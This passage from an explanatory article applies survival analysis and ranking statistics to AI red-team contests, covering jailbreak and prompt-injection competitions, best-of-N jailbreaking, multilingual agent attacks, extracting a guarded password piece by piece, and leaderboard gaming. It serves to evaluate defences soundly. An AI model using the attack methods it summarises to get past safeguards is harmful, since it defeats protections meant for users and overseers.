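The same calculation corrects the ranking in OpenAI's test of GPT-5-Mini, where a misleading average put the monitored model below the unmonitored one. Dividing all attempts by the number of broken tasks gives about 91 attempts per break for the original model, 448 for the trained version and 608 for the trained version with the monitor, which matches the order by success rate. These figures are a little too high if workers kept attacking tasks they had already broken.

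D's record is short because D entered late, and the closing date did not depend on D's strength. Survival methods can handle a record that ends for such a reason, but their results would be misleading if D's owner had withdrawn it on the tenth day because attackers were getting close.

### The Kaplan–Meier curve

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of defences still unbroken after each length of exposure, without assuming a constant hazard. At each length of exposure where at least one defence broke, the organiser counts the defences that were unbroken and still under observation just before, *n*, and those that then broke, *d*. The organiser then multiplies the previous estimate by 1 − *d*/*n*.

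| Days since entry | Event | Defences at risk | Share surviving the event | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A broke | 6 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 6 | F broke | 5 | 4/5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | D's record ended | 4 | – | 0.67 |
| 12 | B broke | 3 | 2/3 | 0.44 |
| 15 | E broke | 2 | 1/2 | 0.22 |
| 30 | C's record ended | 1 | – | 0.22 |

The median is 12 days, when the curve first falls to half or below. D counts among the defences at risk on days 2 and 6 and then drops out. Just before it leaves, each of the four remaining defences represents a quarter of the 0.67, or one sixth of the field. D's sixth is then split equally among B, E and C, so the later steps are larger. This amounts to assuming that D would have done about as well as those three.

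When the curve is plotted against attempts instead of days, D has no effect on it. D's record ends at 60 attempts, before the earliest break at 300, so the curve is calculated from the other five defences and falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

An organiser who thinks that attackers improve during the contest may prefer to measure time from opening day. D and E then join the defences at risk only when they enter, so the days before entry, when nobody could attack them, don't count as survival. For example, C, D and E were at risk when E broke on day 25. This curve falls to 0.75 on day 2, 0.50 on day 6, 0.33 on day 12 and 0.22 on day 25.

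These curves describe the defences as a group and don't rank them. The 0.44 means that about 44% of defences like these six would last beyond 12 days. With so few entries, that estimate is very uncertain, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 78%. The curve doesn't show whether D would be among the 44%.

### How high could the break rate be?

To judge D itself, the organiser can calculate how likely 60 failed attempts would be at different break rates. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of breaking D, the chance that all 60 fail is (1 − *p*)^60. At a break rate *p* of 10%, this is 0.18%, so a rate that high is hard to believe. At 1%, it is 55%, so 60 failures would be unremarkable.

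By convention, the upper limit is the rate at which a clean record has a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The limit is 4.9% for D's 60 attempts and 0.06% for C's 5,000. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so 3/*n* is a good approximation of the limit once *n* is above about 30. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that an exact formula also allows other confidence levels. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives 99% confidence and raises D's limit to 7.4%.

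B broke on its 300th attempt, which gives a 95% interval for its break rate of about 0.01% to 1.2%. That interval lies entirely inside D's range of zero to 4.9%. D could be much stronger than B or several times weaker, so the organiser cannot justify placing it above B, or placing it last, where sorting by attempts put it. Even C's lead over E is unproven, because C's rate could be anything up to 0.06%, which overlaps E's interval of about 0.001% to 0.12%.

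In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same limit to AI safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answer to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, its harm rate could still be 0.57%. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers on this test 59% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

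A test with no breaks is strong evidence only against break rates high enough that the test would probably have produced a break. Kaur measures this by comparing two possible rates, one half the other. If 520 prompts produce no breaks, the odds of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate are multiplied by nearly 14, but the odds of 0.05% over 0.1% are multiplied by only 1.3. By the same calculation, D's record would multiply the odds of 0.5% over 1% by about 1.4, so it hardly helps to distinguish even those two rates.

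The limit also gives little assurance that D will withstand further attacks. If D's break rate were 4.9%, another 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of breaking it. FAR.AI uses the same reasoning for its lower bounds in dollars, but counts candidate attacks instead of attempts.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. A contest's results likewise depend on how reliably its judge detects breaks. If D's judge misses half of all real breaks, 60 recorded failures are compatible with a true break rate as high as 9.8%, twice the original limit.

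### When 60 attempts are not 60 tests

The calculation treats every attempt as a separate trial, but Kaur argues that when an attacker revises each message after seeing the last answer, the whole campaign should count as one trial. If six people had each run one campaign of ten attempts against D, *n* would be 6. The limit would be 39%, and it would apply to the chance that the next campaign succeeds, not the next message. If one person had made all 60 attempts in a single campaign, *n* would be 1 and the result would rule out only success rates above 95%.

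Attempts may also be only slightly related. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts in each group and *ρ* measures how similar the results are within a group. With groups of ten and a *ρ* of 0.1, D's 60 attempts count as about 32 independent ones, and its limit rises from 4.9% to about 9%. Kaur describes using the reduced number in the formula as a rough approximation, and few contests publish enough data to estimate *ρ*.

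A failed campaign is also stronger evidence for a defence when the attackers break weak defences much more often than strong ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the campaign instead breaks acceptable models 85% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. An organiser could estimate the success rate against weak defences by secretly entering one and seeing how often attackers break it. Without such a check, D might be unbroken only because the attackers could not have broken any defence.

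Tasks with several stages create another difficulty. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider tests that start an AI agent at each stage of a dangerous task and record whether it completes that stage. In their example, the agent fails ten times at each of four stages. They ask how many further attempts, each a single try at one stage, the agent could make while its chance of finishing the whole task stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

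The record supports that claim for at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the stages it has completed. The difference matters for chatbots that guard a secret, because an attacker who extracts one character may not have to extract it again. Repeated failures to get the whole secret in one message would then be weak evidence of how the chatbot would fare against an attacker who collects it in pieces.

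These results assume that the success rates measured in the test still limit the agent's chances in real use, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test does not check this assumption. An average success rate isn't enough to support it. For example, if one attacker in ten has a method that always works and the others have no working method, the average success rate at each of two stages is 10%. Multiplying the rates gives a 1% chance of completing both stages, but 10% of attackers would complete both.

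### Why each defence needs many trials

A single break is also weak evidence. If two defences have the same constant hazard, the chance that one lasts at least *r* times as long as the other is 2/(1 + *r*), so 18% of such pairs would show a gap of at least tenfold. E withstood 7.5 times as many attempts as A, and 24% of equally strong pairs would show a gap at least that large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference at the usual 5% significance level, an organiser would need about 33 breaks of each defence.

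A contest can provide repeated trials of a defence only if the defence stays open after its first break. Each attacker's series of attempts can then be treated as a separate trial, which ends when that attacker succeeds or stops. The SaTML contest left defences open, and its 1,186 pairings of a team with a defence amount to about 27 trials per defence. The trials need a common limit or a record of how long each one lasted, because some attackers give up much sooner than others.

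With many trials, the organiser can draw a survival curve for each defence. Two curves can cross, and the ranking then depends on how the organiser summarises them. Suppose defences X and Y each face ten trials capped at 100 attempts. X breaks in four trials, at attempts 5, 10, 20 and 80, and survives the other six. Y breaks in six trials, at attempts 40, 50, 60, 70, 90 and 95, and survives the other four.

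| Measure | X | Y | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials broken within 100 attempts | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | X |
| Median attempts-to-break | Above 100 | 90 | X |
| Total attempts divided by breaks | 179 | 134 | X |
| Restricted mean | 71.5 | 80.5 | Y |

The restricted mean is the average number of attempts survived within the limit, with unbroken trials counted as 100. It equals the area under the survival curve up to 100 attempts. Counting unbroken trials this way is valid here because every trial had the same limit and the restricted mean describes only the first 100 attempts. Similar arithmetic gave a wrong answer when C and D were treated as broken at the close. On that scoreboard, D's record stopped at 10 days, so the organiser would need to use the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve, which gives a restricted mean of 14 days over the 30-day contest.

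Y does better on this measure because its breaks came later. After 20 attempts, attackers had broken X in three trials and Y in none. The curves meet at attempt 60, and from attempt 70 X does as well as Y or better. An owner who can detect and block an attacker within 30 attempts should prefer Y, but an owner whose attackers can keep trying should probably prefer X.

The choice of limit can also change the winner. If the organiser had allowed more attempts and no more trials had ended in a break, X would have caught up on the restricted mean at a limit of 145. An organiser should therefore choose the limit before seeing the results, and publish the curves so that readers who face different attackers can choose for themselves.

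### Predicting the first unsafe answer

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues apply survival methods to individual prompts in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2026). They define *time-to-unsafe-sampling* as the number of responses a model generates to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. In the simplest case, this is the number of attempts to break for someone who keeps sending the same message.

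The number of responses it takes to get an unsafe one is often too large to observe. If each response has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, it takes 1,000 responses on average, and a tester who generates ten will see no unsafe response 99% of the time. Davidov and colleagues therefore predict a lower bound that the true number should reach or exceed for 90% of new prompts. If responses are independent, the best possible bound in this example is 106. This is far below the average because early failures are fairly common even when the average wait is long.

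The researchers first generate many responses to a set of training prompts and train a second model to predict, from a prompt alone, how long it will stay safe. These predictions can be badly wrong, so they test them on a separate set of calibration prompts. They then adjust the predicted bounds to the highest level at which they estimate that at most 10% of prompts will fail before their bound. The adjusted predictor gives a bound for a new prompt without generating any responses.

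The calibration has a fixed average budget of responses, which the researchers divide among the prompts before generating any. They may give a prompt a higher limit because of its wording, but not because its early responses look suspicious. Extending a limit for that reason would make the point at which observation ends depend on the outcome, and the statistical guarantee would fail.

To save responses, the researchers test a calibration prompt either up to a generous estimate of its bound or not at all. Stopping halfway would use up responses without showing whether the bound held. They choose prompts at random and give more weight to those less likely to be chosen, so a prompt with a one in four chance of selection counts four times. Large weights make the result less stable, so they set the chances to keep the average weight as low as the budget allows. Under their formula, a prompt that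 needs four times as many responses has half the chance of selection, unless the budget is large enough to test both for certain.

In an experiment with 100,000 artificial prompts, the unadjusted predictions missed the 90% target. A simple way of dividing the budget gave bounds that were too high when the budget was small and too low when it was large. The researchers' method stayed close to 90% at every budget and varied little over 20 runs.

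They then took 99,442 sentences from a collection designed to test for toxic language and asked Llama 3.2 1B, a small and now old model, to complete each one from its first half. They generated about 30 million responses. The unadjusted bounds were too cautious this time, and the simple method again failed at small budgets. The researchers' method again stayed close to 90%, and its bounds rose as the budget grew.

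That last result is a problem for ranking models by these bounds, which Davidov and colleagues suggest as one use. The model was the same at every budget, so a higher bound reflected more testing. Two models' bounds could be compared only if the models had the same budget and equally good predictors.

The 90% applies to prompts as a group, so it may not hold for the prompts with the lowest bounds, which may be the ones an owner cares about most. It can also fail if users start sending different kinds of prompts. The guarantee allows each response to depend on earlier ones, as in an adaptive attack, but the experiments did not include such attacks. A toxicity classifier decided what was unsafe, so the results include its mistakes.

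### Survival curves for AI agents

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) used survival curves to compare models that can use software tools. The 176 test cases were 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. An automated attacker tried up to ten plans on each case, with up to ten turns of conversation per plan, and stopped at the first plan that the model carried out completely. A case that survived all ten plans was censored at ten plans.

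| Model (all now superseded) | English cases broken within ten plans |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% |
| Qwen3-Next | 85% |

Talokar and colleagues drew a Kaplan–Meier curve for each model, inverted to show the share of cases broken after each plan. Every unbroken case had the same limit of ten plans, so the curves are just the proportion broken so far. The method would have made more difference if some unbroken cases had stopped earlier.

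They summarise each curve by adding up its ten values, so a case that breaks on the first plan contributes 10 and one that breaks on the tenth contributes 1. They call the average over all cases the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. It is the reverse of the restricted mean, so stronger models have lower values. The models ranked in the same order by this measure as by the final success rate, and the order stayed consistent as the number of plans increased. Unlike the ranking of X and Y, this ranking didn't depend on the choice of limit.

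The researchers also used a Cox model, which compares hazards under different conditions. The hazard here is the chance that the next plan breaks a case that has survived so far. A hazard ratio of 2 roughly means that this chance is twice as high at every stage. If the hazard is 10% per plan, 35% of cases survive ten plans, and if it is 20%, only 11% do. The model gives each harmful task its own baseline difficulty, so an easy task doesn't make a condition look dangerous.

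Talokar and colleagues used the model to compare attacks in six languages with attacks in English, but did not report hazard ratios between the AI models. For Qwen3-Next, the 95% interval for Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74, so the hazard was between 26% and 56% lower than in English. For Gemini 3 Flash, the interval for Urdu was 1.18 to 2.08. Five of the 18 intervals excluded 1, two below it and three above. Chance alone would produce about one. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language.

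The lower hazard in Telugu doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen3-Next was safer. The researchers found that it often called the right tools but made mistakes that left the harmful task unfinished, which did not count as a break, so an agent can survive longer because it is less competent. A single hazard ratio also assumes that the difference between two conditions stays the same throughout. It would describe X and Y badly, since X was more likely to break early on and Y was more likely to break later.

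The language tests also show that an unbroken record may mean little. GPT-5.1 survived all ten plans in English on 98 of the 176 cases, but 58 of those 98 broke in at least one of the other six languages. The same happened in 39 of 71 cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 24 of 26 for Qwen3-Next. The extra languages gave the attacker up to 60 more attempts per case, so some of these cases might also have broken with more attempts in English.

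## How certain is the order of the ranking?

On the invented scoreboard, attackers broke B after 12 days. B would last a different number of days each time if the organiser reran the contest, so a fair ranking would use its average over many runs. If the hazard is constant, the 95% interval for that average, based on this one break, is 3.3 to 474 days. If the average were 3.3 days, B would have had a 2.5% chance of lasting 12 days or more, and if it were 474 days, B would have had a 2.5% chance of breaking within 12. Attackers broke A after two days, which gives an interval of about half a day to 79 days for its average, so A could be stronger than B.

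Suppose one defence lasts twice as long on average as another. If each is broken only once, the stronger defence still breaks first one time in three. Averaging five breaks of each cuts the chance of the wrong order to 14%, and averaging ten cuts it to 6%. Longer rankings are harder to get right. Suppose there are six defences, each lasting twice as long on average as the next, so that the strongest lasts 32 times as long as the weakest. Ranking them by a single break of each would put the strongest first about 60% of the time, and all six in the right order about 5% of the time.

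### Confidence intervals for ranks

Statisticians face the same problem when they rank hospitals and schools. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) gives each institution's rank an interval by comparing every pair of institutions and noting which differences are too large to put down to chance. With this method, a defence's best possible rank is one plus the number of defences that are clearly stronger, and its worst is the total number of defences minus the number that are clearly weaker.

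No pair on the invented scoreboard passes this test. If two defences have constant hazards and one break each, one must last at least 39 times as long as the other for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. The largest gap between two broken defences is 7.5-fold in days and tenfold in attempts. C survived almost 17 times as many attempts as B without a break, but that gap isn't significant either. Each of the six defences could therefore rank anywhere from first to last.

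OpenAI's test of GPT-5-Mini recorded many more breaks, so its ranking is more certain. The last column shows the results of the same method at 95% confidence. The calculation treats the tasks as independent, although each worker attempted several.

| Defence | Tasks broken | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor | 19 of 268 (7.1%) | 1 to 2 |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 31 of 265 (11.7%) | 1 to 2 |
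| GPT-5-Mini | 98 of 271 (36.2%) | 3 |

The original model is clearly the weakest. The other two differ by 4.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of ±5.9 points, so a leaderboard should list them as tied. With more defences, tied groups can overlap. X may be indistinguishable from Y, and Y from Z, while X is clearly stronger than Z. Publishing an interval for each defence's rank avoids having to decide which group Y belongs to.

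The margin must also allow for the number of comparisons. The 24 models in Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge form 276 pairs. If all 24 were equally strong and the organiser tested each pair separately at the 5% level, about 14 pairs would appear to differ. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software that adjusts the margin to the reader's question. Someone who chose one defence in advance needs an interval only for its rank, which takes 23 comparisons. A reader of the whole list needs wider intervals, so that all of them are correct at once. A buyer may instead want the set of all defences that could still be the best.

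Such a set can be large. Al Mohamad and colleagues ranked 61 Dutch hospitals that operate on abdominal aneurysms, each with at least 54 patients. When they ranked by deaths within 30 days, the intervals covered practically the whole table. When they ranked by type of surgery, only seven hospitals could have been first. They conclude that the hospitals' death rates are alike. That may be right, but the estimates based on deaths also had wider margins of error, so real differences would have been harder to detect. Differences between AI defences are also hard to detect in a contest where few attempts succeed.

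A popular shortcut is to simulate the results many times and record how each rank varies. Al Mohamad and colleagues tested one such method, designed to cover all the true ranks at least 90% of the time. When the institutions being ranked differed little, it covered all the true ranks 47% of the time for ten institutions and 3% for 30. Resampling also fails for a defence that nobody broke, because every resample has no breaks either. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a case where resampling gave an interval containing only zero for the attack success rate, while an exact calculation put the upper limit at 3.6%.

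Even a correct interval accounts only for random variation in the sample. Chouldechova and colleagues liken testing AI systems to a medical trial. If researchers compared the three-year survival rate under one treatment with the two-year rate under another, enrolling more patients would make the comparison more precise but no more meaningful. Biased judges cause a similar problem, because they make the same errors however many attempts they score.

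### When attackers differ

The intervals for single breaks assumed a constant hazard. A mix of skilled and unskilled attackers makes the hazard fall, even if the defence doesn't change. Suppose half of the attackers break a defence with probability 0.1 on each attempt and the other half with probability 0.001. On the first attempt, the hazard is about 5%. After 50 attempts each, nearly all the skilled attackers have succeeded and left, and the hazard among those still trying is 0.15%. An organiser who saw only the 51st attempt would think the defence about 33 times as strong as one who saw only the first.

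Real attackers also differ widely. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest that the security companies Hack The Box and HackerOne ran in September 2025. The contest had 11 tasks, such as getting a chatbot to reveal private data. Of 504 registered entrants, 217 solved at least one task. Of those 217, 98% solved the easiest task and 34% the hardest. The 98% is high partly because the group leaves out anyone who failed at the easiest task and solved no other. Only 42% of all registered entrants solved the easiest task.

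Entrants who solved more tasks were far more likely to solve the final one. All 124 who solved at least ten tasks tried it, and 73 succeeded (59%). Of the other 93 entrants, 46 tried it and one succeeded (2%). The final task counts towards the ten, but this hardly affects the comparison, because the published counts imply that 123 of the 124 had solved all the other tasks. The same defence would therefore have looked much weaker in a contest that attracted only the first group than in one that attracted only the second.

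Entrants who solved at least one task also differed in speed. Half found their first solution within about 19 minutes of first opening a task, but 11 took more than a day. The median was 13.6 hours when measured from the start of the contest, mostly because people started at different times. Part of the spread comes from the tasks, since entrants didn't all solve the same one first.

Differences in attackers' skill can reverse a ranking if experts and beginners choose different targets. If 80 experts and 20 beginners attack X, while 20 experts and 80 beginners attack Y, X could break sooner than Y even if X is the stronger defence.

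| | Experts who succeed | Beginners who succeed | All attackers who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 of 80 (50%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 41% |
| Y | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 20% |

X is stronger against both groups, but Y would rank well above it. This kind of uneven effort is a risk in the Gray Swan contests because participants choose their own targets.

The best remedy is to assign attackers to defences at random, so that every defence faces a similar mix of skill. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) did this with an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. The researchers randomly gave each of 15,448 players one of three OpenAI models, all now old, and one of three jobs for the chatbot, such as summarising text. Each player started with two easy levels, then faced three harder ones in random order, and finally a level that combined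 the defences of those three.

Not every level is comparable, even though players were randomly assigned at the start, because they had to beat one stage to reach the next. In one of the three harder levels, the chatbot had long instructions to protect the password. When GPT-4 acted as a general assistant, 93% of players failed at that level, but only 78% failed at the last, which combined similar instructions with two filters. The last level was almost certainly no easier, but everyone who reached it had already beaten the other three, so they were better attackers. The number of attacks per successful player gives the opposite order, with 33.9 for the long instructions and 86.6 for the combination. Pfister and colleagues also point out that the second level was harder with one of the models, so the players who got past it may have been better too.

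If random assignment is impossible, the organiser can estimate skill and strength together. A simple model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ,

where *p* is the chance that attacker *i* breaks defence *j*, *a*ᵢ is the attacker's skill and *d*ⱼ is the defence's strength. The model can place X above Y in the example if some of the same people attacked both. If experts attacked only X and beginners only Y, it couldn't tell a strong defence from a weak set of attackers. It also assumes that each attacker's skill counts equally against every defence, which may be wrong for someone who knows only one kind of attack.

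### When attackers learn and share

When attackers learn from their failures or copy one another, their attempts are not independent, as may be the case with D's 60, and the usual margins of error are too narrow. If the 12,000 or so attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection were independent, the 95% interval for its 0.5% break rate would be roughly 0.4% to 0.6%. If instead 140 people made about 86 attempts each, and the results within one person's attempts had a correlation of 0.1, the 12,000 attempts would be equivalent to about 1,300 independent ones, and the interval would be 0.1% to 0.9%. The gap to Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, would still be clear, but two models half a percentage point apart might no longer be distinguishable.

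An organiser can measure the effect by resampling attackers instead of attempts. A program draws attackers at random, allowing repeats, keeps all of each one's attempts, and recalculates the difference between two defences. The spread of the results over a few thousand repetitions shows how much the difference depends on who took part. The organiser can use that spread as the margin of error in the pairwise comparisons, which avoids the fault that Al Mohamad and colleagues found in simulating the ranks directly.

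Resampling people doesn't help if they share methods. In the extreme case, one person finds a way through and everyone else copies it. The log might then contain hundreds of breaks from only one independent search, and the uncertainty is as large as it was for B's single break. Organisers can fix this by dividing the attackers at random into groups that cannot communicate and having each group attack a fresh copy of every defence. Each group's time-to-break is then a separate trial. If one defence takes twice as long to break as another on average, using ten groups would reduce the chance of ranking them in the wrong order from one in three to about 6%, provided that no method leaked between groups.

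Learning also matters when the same person attacks several defences, because the later ones face a more experienced attacker. Pfister and colleagues' game presented its three harder levels in random order, which spread this advantage evenly among them. The final level always came after them, so it still faced more experienced attackers.

### When attackers give up

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that attackers who stop would have done about as well as the rest, but people often stop because they are making no progress. Statisticians call this *informative* censoring, because the decision to stop is then evidence about the defence.

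The Kaplan–Meier estimate makes a defence look weaker than it is when attackers with poor prospects leave, and stronger when skilled attackers leave. In the earlier mixture, 52% of attackers would succeed within 50 attempts if everyone kept trying. If the weak attackers who haven't succeeded all give up after ten attempts, only the skilled ones remain and the estimate rises to 99%. If the skilled attackers leave after ten attempts instead, perhaps for a contest with better prizes, the estimate falls to 36%.

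The first kind of departure is probably more common, because a hard target discourages weak attackers most. It also affects strong defences more than weak ones, so it narrows the gaps between them and can reverse their order. Leaving out unsuccessful attackers altogether causes a similar bias, as when Pfister and colleagues calculate attacks per successful player. With GPT-4o-mini summarising text, successful players averaged 2.0 attacks at the final level and 9.8 at the much simpler second level, even though 83% of players failed at the final one.

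Another choice is whether to count people who never start. Pfister and colleagues report that 2.9% of players beat the final level when the chatbot acted as a general assistant. That equals the 0.7% of all players who beat the final level divided by the 24.4% who passed the three levels before it, so the 24.4% probably includes people who never attacked the final level. Their table of failure rates implies a success rate of around 20% for two of the three models.

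In the Hack The Box contest, 47 of the 217 active entrants never tried the final task. If they had succeeded as often as those who tried, the overall success rate would have been 44%. But all 47 had solved fewer than ten tasks, and of the similar entrants who did try the final task, only one in 46 succeeded. If the 47 had succeeded at that lower rate, the overall rate would have been 35%.

A sensitivity analysis repeats this kind of calculation under different assumptions to check whether the order changes. Suppose 100 people attack each of two defences, and each person is meant to make 50 attempts.

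| | Succeeded | Quit early | Failed after 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Y | 25 | 30 | 45 |

Counting attackers who quit as failures puts Y ahead, since 25% of attackers broke it, compared with 30% for X. If they are left out, X leads, at 33% compared with 36% for Y. Even if none of the ten who quit against X would have succeeded, Y would lose its lead if at least five of the 30 who quit against Y would have. The organiser can publish that number so readers can judge whether it is plausible.

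Preventing attackers from quitting early is better than correcting for it afterwards. A fixed budget, such as 50 attempts or two paid hours on each assigned defence, gives every attacker the same stopping point unless they succeed first. This works only if attackers make serious attempts throughout, so organisers should pay for attempts on targets that seem hopeless and check that attackers are not sending filler to reach the total.

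### Beyond the last attempt

Most tests stop after a few hundred or a few thousand attempts, while an attacker with a script could make far more. It is tempting to extend the curve. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent AI models thousands of random variations of 159 harmful requests and found that the success rate roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*),

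where ASR is the share of requests broken within *N* attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants for each model. Once most requests have broken, the left side is close to the share still unbroken. With *b* at 0.3, ten times as many attempts would halve that share. Using results from the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted the final success rates, at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and sound, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low for models with high final rates.

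*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a curve could arise. If a request has a constant chance *p* of breaking at each attempt, its chance of surviving falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. But easy requests break early and hard ones remain, so the average survival rate over all requests falls more slowly. This average follows a power law if the density of *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1) near zero, where the very hard requests lie. Llama 3 8B, an older model, did not follow the power law because every request broke within the test, so there were no very hard requests to slow the curve.

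*Escaping Alignment*, published in September 2026, disputes the power law itself. Its model assumes that break rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires. The exponent should then keep rising as attempts accumulate, and in the test data it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000. Making ten times as many attempts breaks about a fifth of the remaining unbroken requests at an exponent of 0.1, and 99% of them at an exponent of 2.

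The new model also predicted better. It was fitted to at most 100 attempts on two small open models and checked at up to 10,000. Its prediction of the share of requests still unbroken was typically off by a factor of no more than about 1.2 under all three judging methods, while a power law's was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20. This is a harder test than the one in 2024 because it extends the curve a hundredfold instead of tenfold. It also measures error as a factor of the unbroken share, instead of in percentage points of the success rate. An error of 4.6 points is small relative to a success rate of 95%, but it could nearly double the 5% of requests still unbroken. The two results therefore conflict more over whether the exponent is fixed than over accuracy.

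On that question, the 2026 evidence is stronger for the models it covers, but all five were small open models, and most of the tests added random noise to a model's internal representation of the text instead of varying the wording. *Depth, Not Breadth* gives a separate reason to doubt simple curves. Some of its requests broke on nearly every attempt while the rest rarely broke, and a standard smooth distribution could not describe both groups.

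The shape of the curve matters for a ranking because two defences can change places beyond the tested range. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of breaking any request to defence X, while for defence Y the chance is 10% for half of the requests and 0.01% for the other half. After ten attempts at each request, attackers have broken about 10% of requests on X and 33% on Y. After 1,000, they have broken nearly all requests on X and 55% on Y. *Escaping Alignment* also predicts that a defence whose requests vary widely in difficulty does worse against a few attempts and better against many.

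Requests that never broke must stay in the analysis as censored results, as C and D did. When *Escaping Alignment* left out the requests with too few breaks to fit individually, the typical break rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6% to 13% per attempt. An organiser who wants to extend the curves can fit several kinds of curve to the early attempts, check each against later attempts already in the log, and publish an order only where the curves that pass this check agree. These curves describe random variations of fixed requests, not adaptive attacks, so they cannot predict how a defence would rank after 10,000 attempts by people.

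## How can attackers, defenders and organisers game the ranking?

A margin of error accounts for luck, but not for people who change their behaviour to suit the scoring rule. Researchers and organisers have documented some of these tactics. We can infer from the rules that others would work, but not that anyone has used them.

### Entering late

Defenders can gain by entering late if the organiser lists unbroken defences first, as in the sorting rule that put D second on the invented scoreboard. A defence with a constant hazard of 10% a day has about a 5% chance of surviving 30 days, a 37% chance of surviving ten and a 90% chance of surviving one. Under that rule, even a weak defence will probably rank well if it enters on the last day.

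The WhibOx points weaken this incentive, but the closing slides from WhibOx (2019) report that designers still rushed to post programs just before the deadline. A designer who expected a program to last less than 20 days lost nothing by waiting until then, and could hope that attackers would be busy with the other new programs. The slides don't give a reason for the rush, though, and designers may just have finished their work at the last minute.

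An organiser can remove the advantage by opening all the defences to attack on the same day and closing them together, but then anyone whose model comes out a week later has to wait for the next contest. Giving each defence 30 days from its own entry avoids the wait, but later entrants then face attackers who have had more practice.

### Entering many times

WhibOx lets a designer post several programs, and the winner is whoever posted the program with the highest peak score. Suppose a designer posts ten equally strong programs, each with an independent constant hazard *h*. The first break comes after 1/(10*h*) on average, the next after a further 1/(9*h*), and so on. The last program therefore survives for an average of

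(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) / *h* ≈ 2.9 / *h*.

If ten equally strong programs each last ten days on average, the longest-lasting one lasts 29 days on average. If points grow with the square of survival time, it earns about five times as many points on average as a single entry would.

Treff's count of the 2017 entries shows that one designer posted 19 programs of the same type, but it does not give the reason. Such a designer would gain much less than the calculation suggests if one attack broke them all. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2021 contest from the perspectives of the team that broke the most programs and the team that designed the two winners. With few exceptions, automated attacks were enough to recover the keys, so the same script would probably have broken ten variants of one design within hours of one another.

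The best-documented case of hidden variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for general chatbots. Visitors see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that a handful of providers could test several variants privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The software developer Simon Willison points out that some of these researchers had submitted their own models to the Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes that the extent of the problem is disputed and cites a reply from the Arena's operators.

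*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates the gain from this practice as the expected maximum of *K* random draws from a bell curve, where *K* is the number of variants, multiplied by the size of the noise in the scores. For 27 variants, the gain is about two standard deviations of that noise. The formula assumes the variants are independent, but variants of the same model rarely are. In worked examples from *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026), 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

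Outsiders do not know how many variants a developer tried or how similar they were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many variants a developer could have tried before a published lead stopped being statistically convincing. They examined 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had tried only one model. Hidden variants matter mainly for the other three leads, one of which was no longer convincing once Yang and Chen allowed for three variants.

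Luck inflates the top score even when each entrant submits only once. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studied 14 benchmarks and found that correcting for luck changed the leader's score by more than one percentage point in seven.

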